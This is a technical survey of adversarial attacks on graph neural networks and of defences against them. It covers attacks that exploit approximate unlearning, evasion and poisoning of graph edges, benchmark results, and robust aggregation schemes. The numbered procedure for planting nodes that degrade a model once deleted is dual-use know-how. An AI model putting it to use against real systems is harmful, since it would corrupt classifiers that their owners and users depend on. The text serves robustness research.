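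An unnatural input doesn't hinder an attacker if nobody notices it. However, Finkelshtein and colleagues did little harm by masking a single node in Pubmed.

### Planted nodes that do harm when deleted

An attacker can rarely delete other people's accounts but can usually delete their own. *Attack by Unlearning* (Zhang, Wang and Wang, March 2026) presents an attack that uses this. The attacker adds new accounts to a graph, waits until the owner has trained a GNN on it, and then asks the owner to delete those accounts. Privacy laws such as the EU's General Data Protection Regulation can make such requests hard to refuse.

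A model retains what it learned from an account even after the account is deleted from the database. Retraining from scratch would remove this information but takes a lot of compute, so researchers have developed approximate unlearning, which adjusts the existing weights to imitate retraining. The attack exploits errors in that adjustment.

One simple method, gradient ascent, changes the weights so that the loss on the deleted nodes rises while the loss on the others stays low. Let $L_P$ be the loss on the planted nodes and $L_R$ the loss on the remaining labelled nodes. A single step of size η gives

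$$\theta' = \theta - \eta\,\nabla\big(L_R - \gamma L_P\big)$$

where γ sets how strongly the method favours forgetting. If training has reached a minimum of the total loss, then $\nabla L_R = -\nabla L_P$, and the step becomes $\theta' = \theta + \eta(1+\gamma)\nabla L_P$. For a small step, the loss $L_U$ on the unlabelled nodes therefore changes by about

$$\Delta L_U \approx \eta\,(1+\gamma)\; \nabla L_U^{\top}\, \nabla L_P$$

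Planted nodes do the most harm when the weight changes that raise their loss also raise the loss on the nodes the owner wants to classify. The model can work well before the deletion because its weights have not yet changed in this way.

The attacker doesn't know the owner's model or unlearning method, but sees the graph and the training labels. The attack works as follows:

1. Train a surrogate GCN and use its predictions as stand-ins for the missing labels.
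2. Add the planted nodes with random or copied features and edges.
3. Simulate one step of gradient ascent that forgets the planted nodes.
4. Adjust their features and edges to raise the loss on the unlabelled nodes after that step. Apply a penalty if forgetting ordinary nodes would also do harm.
5. Repeat steps 3 and 4, then keep only the strongest edges of each planted node.

Zhang, Wang and Wang planted nodes equal in number to 5% of the graph's nodes, or about 135 on Cora, with five edges each. They trained a two-layer GCN on 90% of the original nodes and tested it on the rest. They then unlearned the planted nodes with gradient ascent or one of two influence-function methods, GIF and CEU. The table gives accuracy in per cent before and after unlearning, averaged over five runs. Flickr is a graph of images from the photo-sharing site. In the rows without planted nodes, the owner unlearns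 ordinary nodes.

| Unlearning method | Planted nodes | Cora | Citeseer | Pubmed | Flickr |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GIF | No | 85.0 → 84.6 | 73.6 → 72.0 | 83.1 → 81.8 | 43.6 → 43.5 |
| GIF | Yes | 81.6 → 61.0 | 73.8 → 20.7 | 83.5 → 24.4 | 43.2 → 28.6 |
| CEU | No | 82.1 → 81.9 | 72.4 → 70.8 | 80.8 → 79.6 | 44.4 → 44.4 |
| CEU | Yes | 79.0 → 58.0 | 72.7 → 22.8 | 81.0 → 21.5 | 43.2 → 28.6 |
| Gradient ascent | No | 84.4 → 81.8 | 74.2 → 68.1 | 83.2 → 81.6 | 44.6 → 43.4 |
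| Gradient ascent | Yes | 82.6 → 47.9 | 73.5 → 41.4 | 82.8 → 68.0 | 43.2 → 30.1 |

Accuracy fell most on Pubmed, by 59.6 points under CEU and 59.1 under GIF. These figures are averages, and some results varied widely between runs. For GIF, the standard deviation of the final accuracy was about 14 points on both Pubmed and Flickr.

The planted nodes barely affected accuracy on Citeseer and Pubmed before the deletion, but on Cora they had already lowered it by about two to three points, which an attentive owner might notice. Planting more nodes or giving them more edges strengthened the attack at first, but the effect soon levelled off.

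The penalty in step 4 also worked. After GIF unlearned an ordinary node from a Citeseer model with planted nodes, the model's F1 score was 72.9% with the penalty and 65.2% without it. An owner who handles only requests to unlearn ordinary nodes would therefore see little sign of the attack.

### Deletion and the error of unlearning

Exact retraining without the planted nodes would produce a model trained on the original graph, so deleting them should repair any damage they did rather than cause more. In the poisoning attack on the citation networks, by contrast, the GCN trains from scratch and loses accuracy because useful information is missing.

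Zhang, Wang and Wang do not report the accuracy after exact retraining, but the model without planted nodes is a close substitute because it was trained on the same original graph. In the GIF experiments on Pubmed, that model had 83.1% accuracy before any unlearning. The attacked model had 24.4% after the deletion, so the approximate method fell almost 59 points short of the estimated accuracy of exact retraining.

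Their formal objective leaves the planted nodes in the graph when the model is scored after unlearning. If the experiments did the same, messages from those nodes could explain part of the gap, but they are unlikely to explain much of it. The same nodes were present before unlearning, when accuracy was still 83.5%, and the main change between the two measurements was in the weights.

Some unlearning methods fail even without a carefully designed attack. When Zhang, Wang and Wang planted nodes with random features, labels and edges on Cora, unlearning them by gradient ascent lowered accuracy from 83.0% to 51.7%, almost as much as with the optimised nodes. On Pubmed, unlearning random nodes with CEU lowered accuracy from 79.5% to 38.5%. On Cora, accuracy rose slightly after GIF unlearned the random nodes, so GIF's 20.6-point loss with the optimised nodes depended on the attacker's design.

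Chen and colleagues also find that gradient ascent can badly damage a GNN, because nothing limits how far the weights move as the loss on the deleted data rises. They replace it with an objective whose steps shrink once the model is much less confident about the deleted data. In their experiments they delete edges, not nodes. Other methods divide the graph into parts, train a separate model on each, and retrain only the models whose parts contained deleted nodes. Because these methods retrain instead of adjusting old weights, an attacker who planted nodes would have no faulty adjustment to exploit. Zhang, Wang and Wang did not test this, since they attacked only approximate methods.

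## How large the losses are under comparable tests

The attacks in the previous sections differ in what they change, when they change it and by how much, so a larger drop in accuracy does not by itself mean a stronger attack. The table lists results on Cora for the main kinds of attack, with accuracy in per cent.

| Attack | Change and budget | Timing | Model | Before | After |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
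| RL-S2V, Dai and colleagues | Delete one edge near each target | After training | GCN | 81.0 | 71.2 |
| Finkelshtein and colleagues | Alter the features of one neighbour of each target | After training | GCN | 80.5 | 61.2 |
| GC-RWCS, Ma, Ding and Mei | Add the same noise to 27 nodes | After training | GCN | 85.6 | 78.5 |
| GC-RWCS, Ma, Ding and Mei | Add the same noise to 27 nodes | After training | JKNetConcat | 86.2 | 52.7 |
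| GAIM, Yang and colleagues | Alter 27 nodes, each in its own way | After training | GCN | 86.3 | 67.6 |
| *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* | Remove 21 labelled papers from the training set | Before training | GCN | 81.1 | 57.9 |
| PR-BCD, rerun by Ngo and colleagues | Add or delete one edge for each target | After training | Tuned GCN | 100 | 67.9 |

Dai and colleagues deleted one edge for each of 1,000 targets and restored the graph in between. Making all those deletions at once could remove up to 18% of Cora's edges. Ma, Ding and Mei altered the graph once and counted the errors over all test nodes, which is a much harder task for the attacker per target. *Characterizing the Influence of Graph Elements* retrained the model, so its accuracy loss includes whatever the model failed to learn. The last row starts at 100% because Ngo and colleagues attacked only nodes that the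 model had classified correctly.

Some of these differences disappear if we count only the nodes that the model classified correctly before the attack. For a GCN on Cora and a budget of one edge per target, RL-S2V flipped about 12% of these nodes, and PR-BCD flipped 32% in the rerun. When Finkelshtein and colleagues let the attacker add or delete any edge, it flipped about 63%. The three experiments use the same nominal budget and kind of model, but they differ in whether the attacker may add edges, what it knows about the model, and which nodes it targets.

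Papers use the name GradArgmax for different attacks. Dai and colleagues defined it to add missing edges as well as delete existing ones, but *Adversarial Attack on Large Scale Graph* (Li, Xie and colleagues, 2020) describes it as only able to delete edges, because it stores only existing edges to save memory.

### The design of the 2026 benchmark

In May 2026, Ngo and colleagues published a benchmark that runs seven attacks under the same conditions on six datasets. It took 453,461 training runs, of which 98,960 tested the attacks and defences and the rest tuned the models.

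Six of the attacks come from earlier papers. Nettack recalculates the target's class scores for each candidate edge. GOttack does the same for a shorter list of candidates, which it picks by their position in small patterns of connections. FGA uses the gradient of the loss for every pair of nodes, much like GradArgmax, while SGA, by Li and colleagues, computes gradients only in a small subgraph around the target. PGD and PR-BCD assign a probability to each possible edge change, adjust the probabilities by gradient and then draw the changes at random. Ngo and colleagues designed the seventh attack, L1D-RND, as a simple baseline.

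The published attacks are grey-box and use a surrogate GCN, which is linear for Nettack and SGA. The surrogate is the same for every target model.

The four undefended models are the GCN, the graph isomorphism network (GIN), GraphSAGE and PNA. GraphSAGE processes a node's own representation separately from those of its neighbours, and PNA combines several ways of aggregating neighbours. Ngo and colleagues tuned every model on each split of the data. For the GCN, they tried 2,187 combinations of settings, such as two to four layers and three learning rates, and kept the one with the best accuracy on unaltered validation nodes.

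They trained on 10% of the nodes, used another 10% for validation and chose the targets from the remaining 80%. Part of the choice depends on a node's margin, which is the model's score for the correct class minus its highest score for any other class:

$$M_v = g(v)_y - \max_{c \neq y} g(v)_c$$

A node's margin is its score for the true class minus its score for the runner-up, so scores of 0.5 and 0.4 give a margin of 0.1. For each run, the researchers chose 50 correctly classified nodes: ten each with the highest degree, the lowest degree, the largest margin and the smallest margin, plus ten at random. With five splits and three runs per split, each published rate on the smaller graphs summarises 750 attacks.

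### One edge and five edges

PR-BCD, used as an evasion attack with one changed edge, made the tuned GCN misclassify 32.13% of the targets on Cora (241 out of 750). The rates for the other five published attacks ranged from 26.27% to 29.60%. Results typically varied by about four points between runs, so the ranking of these attacks is not very reliable.

The next table gives the GCN's misclassification rate in per cent after retraining on the altered graph, with one and five edges changed per target.

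| Attack | Cora, 1 | Cora, 5 | Citeseer, 1 | Citeseer, 5 | Pubmed, 1 | Pubmed, 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nettack | 33.5 | 63.1 | 36.4 | 63.3 | 34.1 | 58.4 |
| FGA | 30.0 | 65.1 | 31.9 | 63.7 | 35.3 | 58.0 |
| GOttack | 33.3 | 63.2 | 34.3 | 62.0 | 35.6 | 59.2 |
| PR-BCD | 32.8 | 63.7 | 34.3 | 63.7 | 29.6 | 54.4 |
| SGA | 29.3 | 63.7 | 25.2 | 60.3 | 34.1 | 54.4 |
| PGD | 31.7 | 58.5 | 30.8 | 57.7 | 33.6 | 45.5 |
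| L1D-RND | 15.5 | 34.7 | 16.3 | 42.9 | 9.7 | 23.2 |

With five edge changes, the best attacks on Cora flipped about 65% of the GCN's targets and more than 70% on some other models, with a high of 74.9% for Nettack against PNA. Each further change adds less than the one before. FGA's evasion rate on the GCN rose from 27.9% with one edge to 46.1% with two, 55.7% with three, 60.9% with four and 64.7% with five.

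This is far from Nettack's original result on Cora-ML, where only 1% of the targets were still classified correctly after a direct attack. In that test, Zügner and colleagues let the attacker make two more changes than the target had neighbours, and they did not deliberately include hubs among the targets.

Nettack was the strongest attack overall on the three citation networks. With one edge altered, its average rate over all four models was about 28% as an evasion attack and 32% as a poisoning attack. Part of that rise may come from retraining alone, which can change the predictions for the ten targets with the smallest margins. Retraining on the unaltered graph would measure this effect.

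GraphSAGE was the most resistant to attack. Nettack's evasion rate against it averaged 44.8% over the three networks and all five budgets, compared with 48.5% against GIN. GraphSAGE treats a node's own representation separately, which may help because a new neighbour cannot dilute that part.

### A baseline that needs no model

L1D-RND first decides at random whether to add or delete an edge. To add one, it draws a random sample of nodes that are not yet neighbours of the target and links the target to the one with the highest degree. To delete one, it samples the target's existing neighbours and cuts the edge to the node *u* with the highest influence score:

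$$s(u) = \sum_{w \in N(u)\cup\{u\}} \lVert x_w \rVert_1$$

The double bars stand for the sum of the absolute feature values of node *w*. In Cora, the score is the number of words in a paper plus the number in each of its neighbours, so a paper with many neighbours tends to score highly whatever it is about. The attacker needs the edges and features but no labels, surrogate model or gradients.

Against the GCN on Cora, the baseline's evasion rate with one edge changed was 13.2%, about 40% of PR-BCD's. Adding or deleting one edge at random gave the same 13.2%. With five edges, the baseline reached 32.1% and random edits reached 30.4%, so the baseline's preference for hubs and large feature values made almost no difference in this test. Many of the flipped predictions were probably for the low-margin targets, which the model had barely classified correctly before the attack.

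The preference mattered more for PNA. With five edges, the baseline flipped 53.1% of PNA's targets on Cora, while random edits flipped 39.1%. With one edge, the baseline beat all six published attacks against PNA on all three citation networks. Ngo and colleagues also tested a version that only adds edges, which often did better than the full baseline.

Gradients can still be useful, since the published attacks did about twice as much damage to the GCN. But these results show that a comparison between elaborate attacks can leave out a simple rule that beats all of them on a particular model.

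### Graphs whose neighbours differ

Two of the datasets, Chameleon and Squirrel, consist of linked Wikipedia pages, and connected pages often belong to different classes. On these heterophilous graphs, Nettack fell from second place among the attacks to last, while PR-BCD stayed at or near the top. The table gives evasion rates, in per cent, for the GCN with one changed edge.

| Attack | Cora | Chameleon | Squirrel |
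|---|---|---|---|
| PR-BCD | 32.1 | 58.0 | 69.9 |
| FGA | 27.9 | 62.4 | 62.4 |
| SGA | 26.3 | 45.5 | 52.0 |
| PGD | 29.3 | 44.0 | 47.7 |
| L1D-RND | 13.2 | 21.9 | 24.9 |
| GOttack | 28.5 | 23.5 | 13.3 |
| Nettack | 29.6 | 3.1 | 1.9 |

Nettack became almost ineffective. Its linear surrogate cannot fully explain this, because SGA also uses a linear model and still flipped about half of the targets. Nettack's rule for preserving the distribution of neighbour counts may exclude the most harmful edges, but no experiment in the benchmark tests that rule separately.

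The baseline's 24.9% on Squirrel is an average across runs, with a standard deviation of 33 points. One would expect that spread if adding an edge flipped about 70% of the targets in some runs and deleting an edge flipped almost none in the others. The rate rose to 64.5% with two edges, when an addition is more likely.

One edge caused more errors on the heterophilous graphs than on the citation networks, 34.0% against 27.8% on average. Five edges caused more errors on the citation networks, 52.2% against 46.9%. These averages include all attacks and every undefended model that finished, but they do not cover the same models for both groups of graphs, because PNA did not finish on either Wikipedia graph and GIN did not finish on Squirrel.

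### Influential nodes and vulnerable nodes

High-degree targets on the citation networks were hard to flip, even though the models had no defence. Their average misclassification rate was between 0.05 and 0.28, depending on the attack. A breakdown by number of neighbours shows how quickly the risk falls. It gives misclassification rates for Nettack, FGA and PR-BCD as evasion attacks, averaged over the four models.

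| Neighbours of the target | Cora | Citeseer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.88 | 0.84 |
| 3 | 0.79 | 0.71 |
| 5 | 0.61 | 0.47 |
| 8 | 0.50 | 0.26 |
| 10 | 0.31 | 0.35 |
| 12 | 0.47 | 0.19 |
| 15 | 0.18 | 0.01 |

The decline is uneven from about nine neighbours upwards, and the rates there vary much more between experiments. Attacks on features showed a similar contrast, flipping 94.9% of low-degree targets and 11.9% of high-degree ones.

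This only seems to conflict with attacks that target well-connected nodes to do the most damage. Those attacks alter a hub to change its neighbours' predictions, whereas the benchmark's attacks are meant to change the prediction for the hub itself.

With plain averaging, the two directions are related exactly. If $[M^L]_{ji}$ is again the weight of node *i* in the representation of target *j* after *L* layers, then on a graph with undirected edges

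$$\frac{[M^L]_{ji}}{[M^L]_{ij}} = \frac{d_i}{d_j}$$

For one layer, this follows because each node weights its neighbours by one divided by the size of its own group. Over more layers, these weights multiply along each walk, and the group sizes of the nodes in between cancel when the two directions are compared. In the six-node graph, A's group has four nodes and B's has two, so after two layers A has a weight of 0.375 in B's representation and B has a weight of 0.188 in A's. If a hub has 99 neighbours and one of them has no other connections, the hub's weight in that neighbour's representation is 50 times the neighbour's weight in the hub's.

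A standard GCN gives each edge the same weight in both directions, so the asymmetry comes from the different total weights at the two nodes. Suppose none of the hub's 99 neighbours has any other connections. In one layer, each edge has a weight of $1/\sqrt{100 \cdot 2}$, or about 0.07. The weights in the hub's sum total about 7, so one neighbour contributes 1% of the total. The weights in a neighbour's sum total only 0.57, and the hub contributes 12% of that.

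Hubs are also harder to attack than nodes with few neighbours when the budget is fixed. In the one-layer averaging model, suppose the target and its neighbours have an average value of 2, and the attacker links the target to nodes with a value of −9, like B and C. If the target has three neighbours, the values sum to 8, so one new edge turns it red. If it has 20 neighbours, they sum to 42, and the attacker needs five new edges.

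*Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* (2023) avoids this by setting the budget equal to the target's degree. But replacing or outnumbering all of a node's neighbours may change its correct class. A model that keeps its prediction is then wrong rather than robust, which the paper calls over-robustness. Under one attack with this budget, over-robustness made up between 0% and 11.9% of a GCN's measured robustness, depending on the data.

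A large neighbourhood protects a target only if most of its nodes push the prediction towards the same class. Nodes in the Squirrel dataset have more than 80 neighbours on average, yet PR-BCD changed the GCN's predictions for 70% of targets there with one edge each. The contributions of neighbours from different classes may largely cancel out, so that a single new edge can change the prediction.

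A good source of damage is therefore not necessarily a good target, and an attacker may want one node of each kind. Finkelshtein and colleagues found that the better source for attacking a single target can even be a neighbour with few connections.

### How targets and tuning change the result

Many later studies chose their targets as Zügner and colleagues did, half by margin and half at random. Ngo and colleagues compared this selection with their own, which adds the highest-degree and lowest-degree nodes. Attacks succeeded less often with their selection. The drop averaged 9.8 percentage points and was largest on Pubmed, at 15.0. When PR-BCD changed one edge to attack a GCN on Pubmed, its evasion rate was 52.5% with the older selection and 29.6% with theirs.

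They conclude that evaluations that ignore degree overstate how fragile GNNs are. The argument is strong if the concern is prominent accounts, but weaker if it is errors over a whole graph. Ten hubs make up a fifth of the benchmark's targets but only about 0.5% of Cora's test papers. The older selection may give hubs too little weight for some purposes, but the new one gives them far too much for measuring errors over the whole graph. A random sample would estimate the overall risk, and separate rates for each group of nodes would show how the risk varies between groups.

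Tuning the model changed the rates by 5.2 points on average, in either direction. Tuning GIN raised SGA's poisoning rate on Cora with five edges by 20.8 points, while tuning GraphSAGE lowered Nettack's rate on Pubmed by 18.5 points. The settings that give the best accuracy on clean data can therefore make a model much easier or much harder to attack, and testing only one fixed configuration doesn't show whether tuning would raise or lower the rate.

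The original papers rarely controlled for these choices. Ngo and colleagues note that GOttack's evaluation used no repeated random splits, that Nettack's covered only one GNN with fixed settings, and that PR-BCD's did not compare it with Nettack or FGA, even on small graphs.

### Graphs with more than 100,000 nodes

The benchmark's largest graph is ogbn-arxiv, a citation network of 169,343 computer-science papers. It is small by industry standards, but only three of the seven attacks and two of the four models finished within the 120-hour limit. The table gives evasion rates in per cent, each based on 150 attacks over three runs on one split.

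| Attack | GCN, 1 edge | GCN, 5 edges | GraphSAGE, 1 edge | GraphSAGE, 5 edges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SGA | 36.7 | 58.7 | 40.7 | 71.3 |
| PR-BCD | 23.3 | 39.3 | 20.7 | 28.0 |
| L1D-RND | 16.0 | 36.7 | 16.7 | 34.7 |

FGA and PGD ran out of memory because they store a number for every ordered pair of nodes. At four bytes per number, that takes about 107 gibibytes on this graph, more than twice what the researchers' graphics cards could hold. Nettack fit in memory but took about 21 minutes per target, or more than 17 hours for 50 targets with one edge each. GOttack took about ten minutes per target.

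SGA needed about half a second once it had trained its surrogate. It works on a subgraph containing only the nodes within a few steps of the target, usually two. It changes the edge with the largest useful gradient, recalculates the gradients and repeats. Li and colleagues reported that SGA was up to 1,976 times as fast as Nettack for direct attacks on Pubmed. In the benchmark, including the time to train the surrogates, SGA was about 23 times as fast when changing one edge and 89 times as fast when changing five.

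PR-BCD reduces memory use in another way. As *Poisoning × Evasion* (2023) explains, it adjusts the probabilities for only a random block of node pairs at a time, keeping the promising pairs and replacing the rest with new ones. At the end, it draws several sets of edge changes and returns the most damaging set. *Are Defenses for Graph Neural Networks Robust?* (2023) used blocks of one million pairs for 200 rounds on ogbn-arxiv, which has about 14.3 billion pairs, so the search could examine at most 1.4% of them.

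SGA's clear lead over PR-BCD in the 2026 benchmark contradicts an earlier comparison. In *Robustness of Graph Neural Networks at Scale* (2021), which introduced PR-BCD, the attack clearly beat SGA, even on the kind of linear model that SGA uses as its surrogate. PR-BCD had direct access to the attacked model in that test but had to work through a surrogate in the benchmark. That may explain some of the reversal, but the benchmark's surrogate was also a GCN, so it is surprising that PR-BCD did so much worse than SGA against a GCN.

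The 2021 work also ran PR-BCD on Papers100M, a citation graph with about 100 million nodes, in less than 11 gigabytes of memory. An attack can therefore search for damaging edges in a graph of that size, although most published attacks cannot.

For untargeted attacks, *Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* (2023) reports that PR-BCD reduced a GCN's overall accuracy on ogbn-arxiv from 71.9% to 63.1% with a budget of 1% of the edges, to 48.9% with 5% and to 41.8% with 10%. These losses are large, but so are the budgets, since even 1% of this graph's edges is more than 11,000 edges.

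*EvA* (2025), which presents an attack based on evolutionary search, argues that percentages suited to a small graph are unrealistic here and also tests budgets of 0.1% and 0.5%. Even the 0.1% budget allows more than 1,100 changes.

More recent work on defences has run into the same limits. *RGDM* (November 2026) uses a modified version of DICE on ogbn-arxiv and Reddit because Nettack and two other attacks did not scale to them. DICE simply deletes edges between closely related nodes and adds edges between unrelated ones. *Self-supervised Adversarial Purification for Graph Neural Networks* (May 2026) tests its defence on ogbn-arxiv only with attacks designed against other models, because an attack on the defence itself would need too much memory. The paper suggests that this could count as an advantage. But an attacker with more memory, or with a method that needs less, would not face the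 same obstacle, so the failure of an attack to run is weak evidence that the model is robust.

### Influential sets remain untested

The 2026 benchmark does not include RWCS, GC-RWCS, the InfMax methods or GAIM. It also leaves out masking, node removal and attacks on whole-graph classifiers. Its main experiments change edges for one target at a time, so they cannot measure how many errors an attacker causes by altering 27 well-chosen papers at once. The older Graph Robustness Benchmark covers untargeted evasion attacks, but Ngo and colleagues criticise it for omitting poisoning attacks and heterophilous graphs.

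Ma, Deng and Mei got results for GC-RWCS that conflict with those of Yang and colleagues, which shows why such attacks need a common test. A fair comparison would use the same data splits, tuned models, number of altered nodes and permitted feature values for every attack, and would include random and degree-based node selection as baselines. It would also report how many edges the chosen nodes have, since altering ten hubs reaches many more neighbours than altering ten ordinary nodes.

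*EvA* comes closest to this setting on a large graph. One of its tests on ogbn-arxiv limits the attacker to a subset of the nodes, as if someone had bought 1,000 accounts on a social network to influence the predictions for other users. Running the same attack from 1,000 random nodes and from the 1,000 nodes with the highest influence scores would directly measure how much the choice of nodes affects the losses.

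## Why the models are fragile and which defences help

In the 2026 benchmark, one changed edge was enough to flip about a third of the GCN's predictions on Cora. In *Understanding Structural Vulnerability in Graph Convolutional Networks*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2021) trace this fragility to the weighted average in each GCN layer, which a single extreme neighbour can shift by any amount. If they are right, a layer that combines each node's neighbours differently should be harder to attack.

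### Means, medians and the breakdown point

Suppose a node and its four neighbours have the values 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3, and a positive result again means "blue". The mean and the median (the middle value) are both 2. An attacker links the node to new neighbours, each with the value −20.

| New neighbours | Mean | Median |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| 1 | −1.7 | 2.0 |
| 2 | −4.3 | 2.0 |
| 3 | −6.3 | 1.5 |
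| 4 | −7.8 | 1.0 |
| 5 | −9.0 | −9.5 |

One new neighbour turns the mean red, while the median stays blue until there are as many new neighbours as original values. If the new value were −2,000, the mean would fall to about −332 after one addition and the median would still be 2.

Statisticians describe this difference with the breakdown point, the smallest share of bad values that can move a result without limit. For a function *f* and a set *N* of genuine values, it is

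$$\epsilon(f, N) = \min_m \Big\{ \frac{m}{|N|+m} \;:\; \sup_{|\tilde N| = m} \big| f(N \cup \tilde N) - f(N) \big| = \infty \Big\}$$

where $\tilde N$ is a set of *m* added values. The mean breaks down at *m* = 1, so its breakdown point is 1/(|*N*| + 1), or 1/6 in the example. The median's is 1/2, the highest possible, because once half the values are bad, nothing in the numbers shows which half is genuine.

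Real features are finite, and an attacker only has to change the sign of the result. If a node's five genuine neighbours have the values −3, −1, 1, 2 and 4, the median is 1, and adding two neighbours with the value −20 lowers it to −1. The breakdown point is still 1/2, but a median protects a node well only when most of its neighbours have similar values.

### Adding an edge and deleting one

Chen and colleagues trained a two-layer GCN and, for each node, tried every possible change to a single edge at that node. On Cora, adding an edge could change the predicted class of 79.57% of the nodes, and deleting one could change it for 14.26%. On Citeseer, the figures were 84.66% and 13.77%. Allowing either kind of change didn't raise the totals, so an addition could flip every node that a deletion could. One of the flipped nodes in Cora had a degree of 12, and every node within two steps of it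 belonged to the same class as it did.

The figure for additions is far above the benchmark's 32%, probably because the exhaustive search had direct access to the model and fewer of its targets were hubs. The figure for deletions is close to Dai and colleagues' 2018 result, where the most harmful deletion near each target flipped about 13% of the correctly classified nodes.

Deletions are weaker because the mean of the remaining values always lies between the smallest and largest of those values. The node with the values 1, 2, 2, 2 and 3 therefore cannot become red through deletions alone. An attacker limited to deletions can flip a node only if its neighbourhood already contains evidence for another class.

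This also limits attacks that remove whole nodes from the input of a trained model. Each neighbour of a removed node loses one edge, and that edge will rarely be the most harmful one to lose for all of them. The 14% share is therefore a rough upper limit on how much removing one node can affect its direct neighbours, although a hub has many neighbours and an attacker may remove several hubs. Masking has a similar limit, because a blank node adds only zeros to the average. An attacker who can choose a node's features can do much more damage, because the altered node can add an extreme value to every average that includes it.

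The limit doesn't apply to removals before training, which also change the learned weights.

### When an attack changes the correct answer

A different explanation is that some attacks change a node's most probable class, so the model is right to change its prediction. If a paper on databases gains ten citations to biology papers, "biology" may have become the more sensible prediction. This is hard to check on a real citation network, so *Revisiting Robustness in Graph Machine Learning* uses synthetic graphs, where each node's most probable class can be calculated exactly.

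The graphs have 1,000 nodes in two classes. Two nodes share an edge with probability 0.63% if they are in the same class and 0.15% if they are not, which gives each node about as many neighbours of each kind as in Cora. An edge is 4.2 times as likely between two nodes of the same class, so each neighbour of known class multiplies the odds that a node belongs to that class by about 4.2. If features are uninformative, a node with three neighbours in class 1 and one in class 2 has odds of about 4.2², or 18 to 1, of belonging to class 1. Adding two edges to class 2 nodes makes the odds even, and adding a third makes class 2 more likely.

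The next table shows the percentage of nodes whose most probable class changes when the attacker links them to nodes of the other class. The three columns differ in how well the node features predict the class, measured by the best possible accuracy using the features alone.

| Edges added to each target | Features alone: 50.8% | Features alone: 68.4% | Features alone: 92.6% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 14.3 | 9.1 | 1.9 |
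| 2 | 35.9 | 25.7 | 6.2 |
| 4 | 76.5 | 66.6 | 25.7 |
| Number of neighbours plus 2 | 100 | 99.4 | 51.7 |

In a synthetic graph, a single edge changes the correct answer for at most about 14% of nodes. On Cora, a real graph, the best added edge flipped almost 80% of the predictions. Even allowing for the differences between the two graphs, most of these flips must be mistakes.

The objection is much stronger for larger budgets. Nettack almost always succeeded on Cora-ML with the budget in the last row, but that budget would make even a perfect classifier change its answer for nearly every node in the first two columns. The benchmark's rates of about 65% for five edges may also include many reasonable changes of prediction, though its hubs would need more than five new neighbours to change class.

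GNNs can also react too little to changes in the graph. In a test of a GCN on Cora-ML, the attacker linked each target to nodes of one other class, choosing those whose features were most similar to the target's. Half of the targets with a single original neighbour kept their predicted class after more than ten such links were added. This fits the explanation based on averaging, because a new neighbour with similar features barely changes the average, whatever its class, whereas one with unusual features can shift it enough to change the prediction.

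A model is less likely to keep its old prediction after the correct class has changed if it also uses the known labels of nearby nodes. On synthetic graphs with weak features, 30.3% of a GCN's measured robustness against similar-looking neighbours lay beyond the point where the correct class had changed. Combining the GCN's predictions with label propagation, which repeatedly passes known labels along the edges, lowered this share to 20.9% without reducing accuracy.

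### Replacing the average

Chen and colleagues replaced the GCN's average with either a median or a trimmed mean, calculated separately for each entry of the representation. The trimmed mean drops the lowest 45% and the highest 45% of the values, rounding the number dropped at each end down, and averages the rest. It equals the median for groups of up to ten nodes, and most nodes in the citation networks have groups smaller than ten.

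The evaluation used Nettack to attack 1,000 test nodes, with budgets of one to five edges. The table converts the resulting score into a weighted average accuracy in per cent, in which the result for five edges counts five times as much as the result for one. Before training, the Jaccard defence deletes edges between nodes that have no features in common.

| Model | Cora, direct | Cora, indirect | Pubmed, direct | Pubmed, indirect |
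|---|---|---|---|---|
| GCN | 13.7 | 63.3 | 7.6 | 60.8 |
| Jaccard | 25.9 | 71.9 | 14.2 | 62.5 |
| Trimmed mean | 30.0 | 76.9 | 25.3 | 78.6 |
| Median | 30.6 | 76.8 | 24.7 | 79.3 |

The median more than doubled accuracy under direct attacks and did not reduce accuracy on the unaltered graphs (on Cora, it reached 87.0% against the GCN's 86.6%). But the model still misclassified most of the directly attacked nodes. Many nodes have so few neighbours that, after an attacker adds two or three edges, half of their neighbours are new.

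*Robust Graph Neural Networks via Unbiased Aggregation* explains why medians and related methods fail as the budget grows, and presents a replacement called RUNG. It treats a GNN's layers as steps towards the representations *f* that minimise

$$\sum_{(i,j) \in E} \rho\Big( \Big\lVert \frac{f_i}{\sqrt{d_i}} - \frac{f_j}{\sqrt{d_j}} \Big\rVert_2 \Big) + \lambda \sum_i \big\lVert f_i - f_i^{(0)} \big\rVert_2^2$$

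The first sum penalises differences between connected nodes, and the second keeps each node close to its own starting representation $f_i^{(0)}$. The choice of the penalty ρ decides how strongly a neighbour at distance *y* pulls on a node. That pull is the slope of ρ:

| Penalty ρ(*y*) | Behaves like | Pull at *y* = 1 | Pull at *y* = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *y*² | Average (GCN) | 2 | 20 |
| *y* | Median | 1 | 1 |
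| *y* − *y*²/2γ up to *y* = γ, then constant | RUNG, with γ = 3 | 0.67 | 0 |

Under the squared penalty, a more distant neighbour pulls harder. With the median, every neighbour pulls equally hard, so the pulls of several false neighbours add up. RUNG gives an edge the weight

$$\max\Big(0,\; \frac{1}{y} - \frac{1}{\gamma}\Big)$$

so a neighbour at distance γ or more has no effect at all, however many such neighbours the attacker adds. The layers recalculate these weights as the representations change. An attacker who knows this has to use new neighbours that resemble the target, which do less damage. A smaller γ removes more false edges but also some genuine ones, which can slightly lower accuracy on an unaltered graph.

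### GNNGuard and edges between dissimilar nodes

Zhang and Zitnik (2020), in *GNNGuard*, also weaken edges between dissimilar nodes, and their method works as an addition to an existing GNN. It relies on earlier findings that the most damaging attacks add edges between nodes with different features and labels. Each layer proceeds as follows:

1. Compute the cosine similarity of each pair of connected nodes, which is 1 if their representations point in the same direction and 0 if they have nothing in common.
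2. Divide a neighbour's similarity by the total over all neighbours, and scale the results to leave a fixed share for the node itself.
3. Delete the edge for this layer if a learned function of its weights in both directions falls below a threshold.
4. Mix the new weights with those of the previous layer, so that the graph doesn't change too abruptly between layers.

Suppose a paper has two genuine neighbours, with similarities to it of 0.5 and 0.25, and a false one with a similarity of 0.05. Plain averaging gives the paper and each of its three neighbours a weight of 0.25. GNNGuard gives the genuine neighbours 0.47 and 0.23, the false one 0.05 and the paper itself 0.25, and may then delete the false edge.

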